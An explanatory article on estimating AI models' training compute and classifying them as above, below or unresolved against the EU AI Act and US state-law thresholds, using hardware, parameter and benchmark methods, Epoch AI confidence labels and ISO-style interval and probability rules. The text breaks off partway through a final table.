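# Classifying AI models against a compute threshold when training compute is uncertain

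## What is a compute threshold, and why is it often unclear which models cross it?

A compute threshold is a fixed amount of training computation that lawmakers and researchers use to classify AI models. Under the European Union's AI Act, for example, a developer whose model took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train has additional duties. California, New York and Illinois have set similar thresholds at 10^26. Developers of the largest models rarely publish the number of operations, so researchers, journalists and sometimes regulators work from estimates, many of which are too rough to show whether a model is above or below a threshold.

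### Training compute

An AI model consists largely of numbers called parameters, which a computer adjusts gradually during training as it processes a large body of data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in that process. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), named after the format computers use to store numbers with a decimal point.

People often confuse FLOP, a number of operations, with FLOP per second, a speed. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of an Nvidia A100, a chip common in AI training, with a rated speed of 312 trillion operations per second. One A100 running at that speed for a week performs about 1.9×10^20 FLOP. A developer would need about 53,000 A100s to reach 10^25 FLOP in the same week, and more in practice, because chips do not sustain their rated speed during training.

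When a developer has published a language model's size and the amount of its training data, anyone can work out the training compute from a short formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. The 6 is a count of operations. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to produce the model's prediction, and about four more to work out how the parameters should change. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

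6 × (4.05×10^11) × (1.56×10^13) ≈ 3.8×10^25 FLOP

Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a public database of AI models, lists the same figure. The figure is nearly four times the EU threshold and a little over a third of the American one, so small errors in the formula don't change whether the model crosses either threshold.

Which operations count depends on the definition. The formula above covers the main training run, or pre-training. A recital of the AI Act also includes later fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data, and the American state laws include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts at a task. Heim and Koessler would have counted only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning usually added only about 1% when they wrote.

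### The thresholds in use

Lawmakers use training compute as a stand-in for capability because models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and because a developer can calculate it before releasing the model. Critics dispute this use of compute. Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, argued in 2024 that such thresholds may quickly become obsolete. In *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) point to models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which fall below California's threshold even though US government testers found them far easier to hijack than comparable American models.

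In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission treats training compute above 10^23 FLOP as a sign that a model is "general-purpose", provided the model can also generate language or turn text into images or video. Providers of general-purpose models must, among other things, keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The criterion is only indicative. For example, the Commission says that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech would not be general-purpose. Epoch AI uses the same threshold to define the "large-scale" models in its database, but this has no legal effect.

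The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP carries "systemic risk", meaning a risk specific to the most advanced models that could significantly affect the EU market. The provider must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattack. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Amendments to the Act that took effect a week earlier did not suspend the duties on general-purpose models, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. The threshold dates from 2023. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*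 that observers expected tens of models to pass it within months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it, although experts and EU governments had asked it to.

California's *SB 53* (2025) defines a "frontier model" as a broadly capable model trained with more than **10^26 operations**. Anyone who releases one must publish a short transparency report about it. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and summarise their risk assessments. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended in March 2026, uses the same definition and revenue test. It also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement with the state, and it gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with California's 15 days. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the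 law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) also uses the definition. Large developers there must file a disclosure statement from 2027, and from 2028 they must publish a framework and pay for a yearly independent audit. A US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, used the 10^26 threshold before these states did.

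### Who knows the figure

A model's developer can count the operations used in training closely, because it has the training logs and the bill for the chips. A cloud company that rented out the chips could check the count, which Heim and Koessler list among the advantages of compute as a regulatory measure. Everyone else depends on what the developer chooses to disclose.

The laws have given the public little new information about training compute. A transparency report under SB 53 must give the model's release date, languages, intended uses and a few similar items, but not its training compute, and developers may redact trade secrets from what they publish. In the EU, the provider's notification goes to the Commission. If a provider sends no notification, officials who suspect that a model has crossed the threshold start with much the same public evidence as an outside researcher. California's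 legislators seem to have recognized this difficulty. Starting in 2027, a state department must review the definition of a frontier model every year and consider, among other things, whether people other than the developer can verify which models it covers.

For now, even descriptions of the laws rely on estimates of which models they cover. In an October 2025 explanation of SB 53 for a general audience, Singer and Phillips-Robins cited outside analysts' estimates to support their statement that only a few models, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, exceeded 10^26 operations.

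OpenAI left the model's size, hardware and training compute out of its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, citing competition and safety. Competitors could use a compute figure to roughly estimate what a company had spent on a training run, since the cost rises in proportion to compute. They could also compare the figure with the model's test scores to see how efficient the company's methods were. A developer close to a legal threshold might have another reason to withhold the figure, though this is conjecture.

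### Best estimates and intervals

Outsiders estimate a model's training compute from whatever information is available, such as the number of chips and the length of the run, or a remark about cost. They can also compare the model's scores on standard tests with those of models whose compute they know, a method called benchmark imputation. The information can be vague. Epoch AI mentions developers who give the training time only as "months" or the amount of data only as "trillions" of items.

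Estimators use such clues to produce a best estimate, which is the single most representative figure, and an interval, which is the range that probably contains the true figure. For example, Anthropic's comments suggested that training Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, cost a few tens of millions of dollars. Epoch inferred that the run used between 1.1×10^25 and 1.0×10^26 FLOP, with a best estimate of 3.4×10^25.

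That best estimate is in the middle of the interval in terms of ratios, since the lower end is about a third of it and the upper end is about three times as large. It is below the ordinary midpoint, which is about 5.5×10^25. The error factor is the number by which one divides and multiplies the best estimate to get the two ends, here about 3.

Uncertainty in compute estimates is better expressed as a ratio than as a plus-or-minus amount, for two reasons. First, estimators multiply uncertain quantities, such as chips, hours and speed, and an error of a factor of two in any of them changes the result by the same factor. Second, the errors are large relative to the estimates. An interval of 2×10^25 plus or minus 4×10^25 would include negative amounts of computation, whereas a factor of 3 around 2×10^25 gives a range of about 0.7×10^25 to 6×10^25. On a logarithmic scale, where each step is a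 multiplication by ten, an error factor becomes an equal distance on either side of the estimate. The best estimate of 2×10^25 is at 25.3, and the interval runs from 24.8 to 25.8, which includes the EU threshold at 25.

Epoch's database grades its records by how accurate their training compute estimates are. Epoch describes "Confident" records as accurate within a factor of 3, "Likely" records within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" records within a factor of 30, in either direction. It doesn't state how likely the true compute is to fall within these ranges.

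Epoch and others often call such ranges confidence intervals, a term with a stricter meaning in statistics textbooks. There, a 90% confidence interval is a range calculated from a random sample by a method that would capture the true value in 90% of repeated samples. A training run happens only once, and estimates of its compute don't come from a random sample. Someone who gives a 90% interval for that compute usually means that, given the available evidence, they believe there is a 90% chance the true figure lies inside it. Two careful people with the same evidence may therefore give different intervals.

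Beliefs of this kind can be checked when developers later disclose their figures. If an estimator's 90% intervals are well calibrated, about nine in ten should contain the true value. Some estimates also have a measured error, because Epoch has tested benchmark imputation on models whose compute it already knew. Deciding whether a secretive company's model resembles those test cases still takes judgement.

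### Above, below and unresolved

A model is labeled confidently above the threshold if the whole interval for its training compute lies above it, and confidently below if the whole interval lies below it. If the threshold falls inside the interval, the model is labeled unresolved.

Epoch's survey of models near 10^25 FLOP, a snapshot from mid-2025, has examples of each:

- **Confidently above:** Grok-3, from Elon Musk's company xAI. Epoch estimated its training compute at 4.6×10^26 FLOP from the hardware, the training time and the company's statements. Even if that were thirty times too high, the true figure would be about 1.5×10^25, still over the line.
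- **Confidently below:** DeepSeek-V2, a language model whose training compute Epoch puts at 1.0×10^24 FLOP and treats as known. It would have to be wrong by a factor of ten to reach the threshold.
- **Unresolved:** Kling, a video generator from the Chinese company Kuaishou. Video models have no standard tests from which to infer compute, so Epoch went by the quality of the output and the developer's access to chips. It thought Kling was probably under 10^25 FLOP but could not rule out the opposite.

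A model can be unresolved even when the estimator thinks it is clearly more likely to be on one side of the threshold, as with Kling, because the estimator can't rule out the other side. In its survey, Epoch found 22 models in the same position as Kling and estimated that 33 others were at or over the threshold.

A model's label also depends on which threshold is used. With an error factor of 10, Grok-3's interval would run from 4.6×10^25 to 4.6×10^27 FLOP, so the model would be confidently above the EU's threshold but unresolved at California's.

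How many models end up unresolved depends heavily on the error factor. At a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the definitions give these ranges:

| Error factor | Best estimates that leave a model unresolved |
|---|---|
| 3 | about 3.3×10^24 to 3×10^25 FLOP |
| 10 | 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP |
| 30 | about 3.3×10^23 to 3×10^26 FLOP |

In the last row, the top of the range is 900 times the bottom. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year, so a 900-fold increase would take nearly five years. When the evidence is that poor, it can be unclear whether models from several successive generations cross the same threshold.

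## How wide are the estimates, and where does the width come from?

The error in an estimate of training compute can range from a few percent to a factor of 30, depending mostly on what the developer has published. Estimators can multiply the speed of the chips by the length of the run, calculate the number of operations from the size of the model and its training data, or infer the compute from test scores. The result also depends on which activities are defined as training, and better evidence about the run does not settle that definition.

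### Estimating from hardware

An estimator who knows something about the chips multiplies four quantities:

training compute = chips × training time × peak speed per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. It is well below 100% because chips often wait for data from memory or for other chips to finish. The *Estimation* page of Epoch AI's database documentation gives 30–50% as typical of large training runs. *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, gives 20–60% for language models.

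Epoch's documentation works through the case of ImageGPT, an image model that OpenAI announced in 2020. OpenAI said that training the largest version took about 2,500 V100-days, meaning the work of one Nvidia V100 chip for 2,500 days or of 2,500 chips for one day. It did not give the number format (how many bits the chips used to store each number) or the utilisation. Epoch assumed 16-bit numbers, for which a V100 has a peak speed of 1.25×10^14 operations per second, and a utilisation of 30%. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the estimate is:

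2,500 × 86,400 × (1.25×10^14) × 0.3 ≈ 8.1×10^21 FLOP

At 50% utilisation the answer would have been about 1.4×10^22.

The number format matters because a chip can typically do twice as many operations per second when each number takes half as many bits. Developers have also become less open about which format they use. In *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles*, Epoch AI said it could not determine the format for many high-profile recent models. Neither Epoch nor the Commission gives 8-bit operations less weight than 16-bit ones, so a wrong guess can double or halve the estimate.

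GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, shows how the errors combine. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. Each range runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile, so Epoch saw a 20% chance that the true value was outside it. Epoch used these figures to estimate the cost of the run, but we can also use them to estimate its compute if we assume that all the chips ran throughout, that utilisation was 30–50%, and that OpenAI used 16-bit numbers, for which an H100 has a peak speed of 9.89×10^14 operations per second.

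| Input | Low | High | Middle (as a ratio) | Error factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 40,000 | 100,000 | 63,000 | 1.58 |
| Days | 90 | 165 | 122 | 1.35 |
| Utilisation | 30% | 50% | 39% | 1.29 |

The middle values give a best estimate of about 2.6×10^26 FLOP. With every input at its low end the result is 9.2×10^25, and with every input at its high end it is 7.0×10^26, which amounts to an error factor of 2.8. This range is too wide for most purposes, because three separate guesses are unlikely to be badly wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, the estimator can square the logarithms of the error factors, add them and take the square root:

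ln(combined factor) = √[(ln 1.58)² + (ln 1.35)² + (ln 1.29)²] ≈ 0.60

The combined factor is therefore about 1.8. Like the ranges for the inputs, it covers the middle 80% of the probability. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the factor for the middle 90% is about 2.2, which gives an interval of 1.2×10^26 to 5.6×10^26.

That whole interval lies above the American threshold of 10^26, whereas the range built from the extremes starts just below it. GPT-4.5's classification as confidently above the threshold or unresolved therefore depends on whether the errors are independent. The calculation also assumes that the chips spent the whole period on this model, so the estimate is too high if OpenAI used part of the cluster for other work. The estimate is too low if OpenAI used 8-bit numbers for much of the run.

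Most of the uncertainty here comes from the number of chips. If OpenAI published the exact utilisation, the 90% error factor would fall only from 2.2 to 2.0, but an exact chip count would reduce it to 1.7. When a developer publishes its chip-hours, as Meta has done, utilisation becomes the main unknown. A range of 30–50% contributes an error factor of about 1.3, and a range of 20–60% contributes about 1.7. Estimators nearly always have to guess utilisation. Epoch AI's database has a figure for it for 63 of 3,731 models, compared with 860 for the number of chips and 558 for the training time, according to the database's documentation, *Records*.

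### Estimating from parameters and data

The formula 6 × parameters × training tokens doesn't require a guess about utilisation, so Epoch AI prefers it when a developer has published both numbers. It leaves out some operations, mainly those that relate each token to the others in the same text, which increase with text length. For ordinary training runs the omission is small. The formula gives 3.8×10^25 FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B, about 6% less than the 4.06×10^25 that Erben and colleagues got from a detailed calculation that allowed for text length. Meta used texts of about 8,000 tokens for most of the training and texts of 131,000 tokens for only about 5% of it.

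For a well-documented model, the hardware calculation gives nearly the same answer as the formula. Meta reported 1,720,320 chip-hours for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, its 2023 model. Epoch AI calculated 7.7×10^23 FLOP from these hours and an assumed utilisation of 40%. Meta trained the model on 2 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 8.4×10^23, about 9% more. Erben and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which the two methods differed by at most a factor of two, even though the researchers had to guess some inputs.

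Much larger errors are possible with mixture-of-experts models. These consist partly of many sub-networks, called experts, of which only a few process any given token. Only the parameters that are active for a token require computation, so the formula should use that number instead of the total. DeepSeek-V2 has 236 billion parameters, of which 21 billion are active at a time, and DeepSeek trained it on 8.1 trillion tokens:

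- **Active parameters:** 6 × (2.1×10^10) × (8.1×10^12) ≈ 1.0×10^24 FLOP
- **All parameters:** 6 × (2.36×10^11) × (8.1×10^12) ≈ 1.1×10^25 FLOP

The correct compute estimate for DeepSeek-V2 is a tenth of the EU threshold, but using total instead of active parameters gives a figure just above the threshold. DeepSeek published both counts, which show that about one eleventh of the parameters are active, so the mistake is easy to avoid here. If a developer publishes only the total, or neither count, an outsider has to guess the active fraction.

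Undisclosed token counts also widen the estimates, because a model's size is a poor guide to how much data its developer used. The annex to the European Commission's guidelines includes calculations for several small, unnamed language models. One has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, or about 870 per parameter. Another has only 600 million parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, or 60,000 per parameter. The smaller model took more compute to train, at 1.3×10^23 FLOP compared with 7.5×10^22 for the larger one. The much larger Llama 3.1 405B was trained on fewer than 40 tokens per parameter.

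Repeated training data is another source of error. The developer of one of the Commission's example models made 164 passes through a dataset of 61 billion tokens, for a total of about 10 trillion training tokens. Anyone who mistook the dataset size for the number of training tokens would underestimate the compute by a factor of 164. Such mistakes are rare when a developer describes its training in full, but a published dataset size alone may not be enough to estimate compute.

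### Estimating from test scores

When a developer has published almost nothing about training, estimators can fall back on benchmark imputation. For each test, Epoch AI takes the models whose compute it knows and fits a sigmoid (an S-shaped curve) relating their scores to their compute. It then uses the curve to estimate how much compute would normally produce the undisclosed model's score. Its best estimate is the median of the results from all the available tests.

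For a test scored from 0 to 1, the simplest curve of this kind gives:

log10(compute) = m + (1/k) × ln[score / (1 − score)]

Here m is the logarithm of the compute at which a model typically gets half the answers right, and k is the steepness of the curve. Near the top of the curve, small differences in score correspond to large differences in compute. Suppose that ten times as much compute raises the typical score from 50% to 88%, which means k is about 2. Raising the score from 50% to 53% then takes about 15% more compute, while raising it from 95% to 98% requires tripling the compute. Tests that leading models have nearly mastered are therefore of little use for estimating those models' compute.

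Taking the median protects the estimate against one odd result, such as a score on a test whose questions had leaked into the training data, but not against results that are all off in the same direction. This can easily happen, because developers keep finding ways to get better performance from the same compute, and a more efficient model appears on every test to have used more compute than it did. Epoch tried to reduce this error by fitting the curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. It also declined to use the method for Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro, which came out later than the other models, because the result would probably have been too high.

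Epoch tested the method by leaving out models whose compute it knew and estimating their compute from the other models. Four tests left out a single model each, and a fifth left out the whole Llama 3 family, which gave three more estimates. Llama 3.1 405B appears twice in the results because it was left out once alone and once with its family. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Model left out | True compute (FLOP) | Estimate (FLOP) | Error |
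|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0×10^24 | 4.6×10^24 | 4.6 times too high |
| Qwen-2 | 3.0×10^24 | 3.4×10^24 | 1.1 times too high |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9×10^24 | 1.5×10^25 | 1.9 times too high |
| Llama 3 405B | 3.8×10^25 | 2.6×10^25 | 1.5 times too low |
| Llama 3 family, smallest | 7.2×10^23 | 3.5×10^23 | 2.1 times too low |
| Llama 3 family, middle | 6.3×10^24 | 2.0×10^25 | 3.2 times too high |
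| Llama 3 family, largest | 3.8×10^25 | 4.6×10^25 | 1.2 times too high |

Epoch reports a mean error factor of 2.2, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0, and calls such estimates "fairly speculative". The upper end of the range is higher than any error in the table, so Epoch must have based the range on more cases or on a fitted distribution.

Two of the seven estimates are on the wrong side of 10^25 FLOP. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B and the middle Llama 3 model were estimated to be above the threshold but were below it. The method placed only four models above the threshold, so half of those classifications were wrong. Seven estimates are too few to establish how often this happens, but overestimates are what one would expect if newer models are more efficient than those used to fit the curves. With an error factor of 5, the intervals for these two models would have included both the true value and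 the threshold, so the models would have been unresolved. Every other model in the table except the smallest Llama would also have been unresolved.

The method can also underestimate compute. In its mid-2025 survey of models near the EU threshold, Epoch listed GPT-4.5 at 6.4×10^25 FLOP, apparently based on test scores. The calculation above, which uses chips and days, gives about four times as much. The two best estimates are on opposite sides of 10^26, and the lower one is below the other's 90% interval. One possible explanation is that GPT-4.5 performed worse on tests than its compute would suggest.

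Epoch does not use test scores to estimate the training compute of reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, which work through a problem at length before answering. Their scores depend partly on how much compute they use while answering, which is not training compute. The scores are also a poor guide to how much reinforcement learning developers used to teach the models to reason this way. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* examined benchmark data from OpenAI's reasoning models and found that 100 times as much compute while answering typically improved performance as much as 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. A large difference in training may therefore produce only a small difference in scores.

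According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), reasoning techniques allow a developer to reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. Someone who estimated a reasoning model's compute from its test scores, using curves fitted to older models, could therefore overestimate it about tenfold. Most flagship models now reason in this way, so test scores are weak evidence of how much compute was used to train the models that regulators are most interested in.

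### What Epoch's confidence labels mean

The labels in Epoch's database reflect these sources of error. Epoch's short public description of the labels gives no probability, but its documentation defines the ranges as 90% intervals. Epoch has used this definition since June 2024, according to its *Changelog*. The steps are 0.5, 1 and 1.5 orders of magnitude, so the widest factor is more exactly 31.

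| Label | Error factor | Typical evidence | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 | The developer reported the compute, or the estimator had to guess only the utilisation | Llama 2 70B |
| Likely | 10 | Further details are ambiguous | MedBERT, a medical language model whose developers did not report the number format |
| Speculative | 31 | The estimator had to assume plausible ranges for the hardware and the training time | GPT-4 |

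The MedBERT example shows how Epoch chooses a label. The model's developers trained it for a week on a single V100 but did not report the number format, which could change the compute estimate by a factor of four, more than the "Confident" label allows.

Each label applies to a whole record, which may include the number of parameters and the size of the training dataset as well as the compute. Epoch bases the label on the most uncertain of the three. That is usually compute, but if a developer has published its compute and been vague about its data, the label will overstate the error in the compute figure. It is therefore worth reading the notes in the record before using the label to sort models. Some records may have a label but no compute figure, since Epoch has compute figures for only 1,429 of its 3,731 models.

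In its survey of models near 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI instead called estimates "high-precision", "low-precision" or "speculative". The survey does not define these terms, and Epoch's documentation does not connect them to the labels in the database. Most entries fit the natural reading that "high-precision" corresponds to "Confident" and "low-precision" to "Likely". Epoch generally called an estimate high-precision if it came from published parameters and data, and low-precision if it came from test scores or cost.

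Other entries do not fit. The documentation gives GPT-4 as an example of a "Speculative" estimate, while the survey labels it "low-precision". The survey also labels the Claude 3.7 Sonnet estimate low-precision, although the interval it gives has an error factor of only about 3. Several models that the survey marks "speculative", including o1, have no compute figure to which an error factor could apply.

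The classification of some models depends on how the survey's precision terms are interpreted. Epoch calls its estimate for Grok-3, 4.6×10^26 FLOP, high-precision. If this means an error factor of 3, the interval runs from about 1.5×10^26 to 1.4×10^27 FLOP, and Grok-3 is confidently above the American threshold. If it means a factor of 10, the interval includes the threshold and the classification is unresolved. Taking the error factor from the evidence for each model would be safer than converting the survey's terms into numbers.

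### What counts as training compute

Two people who agree on everything that happened during training can still arrive at different compute totals if they count different activities. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a provider checking whether its model has passed 10^25 FLOP should generally count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, in particular any that changed its parameters.

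California's SB 53 is much shorter on this point. It counts compute used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other "material modifications" that the developer makes to an earlier model, and it has no list of exclusions.

| Activity | EU guidelines | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Included | Included |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Included | Included |
| Generating synthetic data that is not public | Included, even for samples the developer discards | Not mentioned |
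| Generating synthetic data that is public | Excluded | Not mentioned |
| Training a larger "parent" model whose outputs the new model learns to imitate (distillation) | Excluded | Not mentioned |
| Training a reward model, which scores another model's answers during reinforcement learning | Excluded | Not mentioned |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | Excluded | Not mentioned |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments | Excluded | Not mentioned |

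The guidelines do not name reinforcement learning in this context, but it changes the model's parameters, so it falls under the general rule.

The rule on synthetic data can have a large effect. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the Commission expects it to count the compute for all 100. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, and training on one takes about six. By the usual formula, a hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens would take 6×10^24 FLOP to train, which is below the EU threshold. But if 1 trillion of those tokens came from a private model with 500 billion parameters, and the developer kept one generated token in ten, then generating the 10 trillion candidates would take another 10^25 FLOP, for a total of 1.6×10^25. An outsider who knew the size of the model and of its dataset, but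 not where the data came from, would wrongly place the model below the threshold.

Erben and colleagues recommended leaving the compute used to generate synthetic data out of a model's training compute. They argued that a developer can reuse synthetic data for other models, much like text written by people, and that an auditor would struggle to identify it in a dataset or work out which model had produced it. They acknowledged that the AI Act's recital supports counting this compute.

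Models built from other models raise a similar problem. Suppose a developer trains ten models with 10^25 FLOP each and combines them into one mixture-of-experts model. Erben and colleagues would by default count only the largest contribution, 10^25 FLOP, because combining models does not necessarily create new abilities. They conceded that a developer could exploit this rule to hide compute. The Commission tells providers to include the compute used to train the weights they combine, which suggests a total of 10^26 FLOP. For this model, the choice of definition changes the total as much as a tenfold error in the estimate would.

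Some disputes about the definition make no practical difference. One common way to train a model on human preferences requires a second copy of the model for reference, and Erben and colleagues considered whether to count the operations in that copy. They estimated that the whole preference-training step took about 5×10^20 FLOP for Tülu 405B, a version of Llama 3.1 405B with additional training. The original training had taken about 4×10^25 FLOP, so counting the copy's operations would not affect which side of a threshold the model is on. They suggested that regulators could exempt activities that add less than 20%.

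Epoch AI's documentation is not entirely consistent about what training compute includes. Epoch defines it as pre-training plus fine-tuning on the page that describes its database fields. On its estimation page, Epoch includes pre-training and any pre-trained models used as components, and says that it records fine-tuning in a separate column. Some developers also count a multiplication followed by an addition as one operation, while Epoch counts it as two, so a published figure may need doubling before comparison with a threshold.

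According to Epoch AI, post-training (fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and anything else that follows pre-training) until recently added only about 1% to the compute of most language models. This changed from late 2024 with reasoning models. Epoch cites one estimate that developers could increase the compute used to post-train these models tenfold every four months, although it did not expect that growth to continue for much more than a year.

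GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, is a good example. Epoch's median estimate of its training compute is 5×10^25 FLOP, and Epoch thinks the true figure is probably under 10^26. It allowed for the final reinforcement learning to have taken 10% to 200% as much compute as pre-training, so the total could be 1.1 to 3 times the pre-training compute. That is an error factor of about 1.7 even if someone knew the pre-training figure exactly. If pre-training took 4×10^25 FLOP, the total would be between 4.4×10^25 and 1.2×10^26, and GPT-5 would be a frontier model under SB 53 only at the upper end of that range.

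A rule that counted only pre-training, as Heim and Koessler proposed, would remove this uncertainty but give a lower figure. Epoch's median estimate of 5×10^25 for GPT-5's total training compute implies between 1.7×10^25 and 4.5×10^25 for pre-training. Both ends of that range are above the EU threshold, so at the median GPT-5 would exceed it under either rule.

Epoch also says OpenAI may have used a larger model to generate training data for GPT-5, and asks whether the compute used to train that larger model should count. Under the Commission's guidelines it would not, but the compute used to generate the data would count if the data were private. The definition of training compute also affects whether GPT-5 used more than GPT-4.5. Epoch thinks GPT-5's final training run was smaller, but that its development as a whole, including experiments, probably took more compute. It bases this on OpenAI's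 spending on research and development compute, which it estimates at about $5 billion in 2024 and projects at about $9 billion in 2025.

An estimator can separate uncertainty about what counts as training compute from uncertainty about the amount by first choosing a definition, then giving an interval for the total under it. If it is unclear which definition applies, two intervals are more informative than one wide one. For GPT-5, one interval would cover pre-training alone, and the other would also include reinforcement learning and private synthetic data. OpenAI could narrow both intervals by disclosing more, but only a regulator or a court can decide which definition the law uses.

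## What rule should sort a model into above, below or unresolved?

The labels defined at the start follow the simplest rule, which classifies a model as above or below the threshold only if its whole interval lies on that side, and otherwise leaves it unresolved. This rule is easy to apply, but the result depends on the probability chosen for the interval to contain the true figure, which estimators don't always state. Estimators can avoid this problem by calculating how likely the model is to be above the threshold. Users of the estimate can then choose probability cut-offs based on the harm each kind of mistake would do.

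### The interval rule

Testing laboratories use the interval rule for checks such as whether a shipment of crude oil contains too much sulfur. *Statistical methods* (2022), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), allows a laboratory to declare that an item meets a limit only if the whole interval is on the permitted side, and that it fails only if the whole interval is on the other side. Any other result is inconclusive. To keep false declarations rare, ISO accepts a large risk of an inconclusive result for an item that only just meets the limit. The previous edition, ISO (2003), put the aim more strongly: once a laboratory has declared that an item conforms, later measurements should not change that status, even if they are more precise. It is reasonable to hold a compute label to the same standard before it describes a model as "confidently" above or below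 a threshold.

If the first interval contains the limit, ISO recommends measuring again, possibly by another method, and combining the results after checking that they are consistent. For training compute, the second measurement could be an estimate from a different kind of evidence. For example, Epoch estimates GPT-4.5's training compute at 6.4×10^25 FLOP, apparently from test scores. If the error factor is 5, the interval is about 1.3×10^25 to 3.2×10^26, so the model is unresolved at 10^26. The hardware calculation in the previous section gave 2.6×10^26 with an error factor of 2.2.

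The usual way to combine independent estimates is to average their logarithms, with weights inversely proportional to the squared logarithms of their error factors. This gives the hardware estimate about 81% of the weight. The combined estimate is about 2.0×10^26 FLOP, with an error factor of 2.0. Its interval runs from just under 10^26 to about 4×10^26, so GPT-4.5 remains unresolved, but only narrowly. ISO also allows a laboratory to use the second result alone. Here that is the hardware estimate, which would place the model confidently above. This may be the better choice, since the hardware evidence is more direct, but the estimator should have a reason for choosing it other than the resulting label.

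The size of the unresolved class depends heavily on the confidence level, which is the probability that the interval contains the true figure. If errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, an estimator can convert a 90% error factor to any other level:

| Confidence level | Precise estimate | Rough estimate | Very rough estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6 | 2.6 | 4.0 |
| 80% | 2.4 | 6.0 | 14 |
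| 90% | 3 | 10 | 30 |
| 95% | 3.7 | 15 | 57 |
| 99% | 5.6 | 37 | 206 |

For a rough estimate, the range of best estimates that leave a model unresolved spans a factor of 100 at the 90% level and about 1,350 at the 99% level, although the evidence is the same.

The choice of confidence level can change a model's label. Epoch AI gives a range of 1.1×10^25 to 1.0×10^26 FLOP for Claude 3.7 Sonnet but no probability for that range. If it is a 90% interval, the model would be labeled confidently above the EU threshold. The corresponding 95% interval would start at about 9×10^24, below the threshold, so the model would be unresolved. This is why ISO wants laboratories to report the confidence level along with the interval. For compute estimates, 90% is a sensible default because Epoch's database already uses it. With 5% of the probability beyond each end, a model labeled confidently above has at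 most a 5% chance of being below the threshold.

The upper end of the range for Claude 3.7 Sonnet equals the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP. ISO counts an interval that only touches a limit as lying wholly on one side, which would put the model confidently below the threshold. However, the upper end is rounded, and the unrounded value could be slightly above the threshold. Willison (2025) provides better evidence than the interval, quoting the business professor Ethan Mollick, who heard from Anthropic that the model would not be considered a 10^26 FLOP model.

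### From an interval to a probability

Two unresolved models can have very different chances of being above the threshold. *Evaluation of measurement data* (reproduced by the International Organization of Legal Metrology, OIML, in 2012), a guide by a joint committee of international measurement bodies, shows how to calculate such chances. If an interval extends past a limit, its ends alone do not show how likely the value is to be within the limit. Calculating that likelihood also requires an assumption about how probability is spread over the possible values.

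For training compute, a natural assumption is a lognormal distribution, which means that the logarithm of the compute follows a bell curve. If m is the median, k is the 90% error factor and T is the threshold, then:

σ = log10(k) / 1.645

P(above T) = Φ(log10(m/T) / σ)

σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm. The number 1.645 appears because the middle 90% of a bell curve extends 1.645 standard deviations to either side of the centre. Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve below a point z standard deviations above its centre, which most spreadsheets can calculate. The second formula is OIML's formula for a single lower limit, with logarithms in place of the measured values.

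For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, m is 3.4×10^25 and k is about 3.0, so σ is about 0.29. The probabilities are:

- **Above 10^25:** Φ(0.53 / 0.29) = Φ(1.82) ≈ 97%
- **Above 10^26:** Φ(−0.47 / 0.29) = Φ(−1.61) ≈ 5%

The same model is thus very likely above the EU threshold and very likely below the American one. These figures assume that the range is a 90% interval. If Epoch meant an 80% interval, the model would have about a 92% chance of exceeding the EU threshold and an 11% chance of exceeding the American one. With a 95% interval, the chances would be about 99% and 3%.

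The next table gives the probability that a model is above the threshold for several combinations of best estimate and error factor. The probability for a best estimate the same distance below the threshold is 100% minus the figure shown.

| Best estimate | Error factor 3 | Error factor 10 | Error factor 30 |
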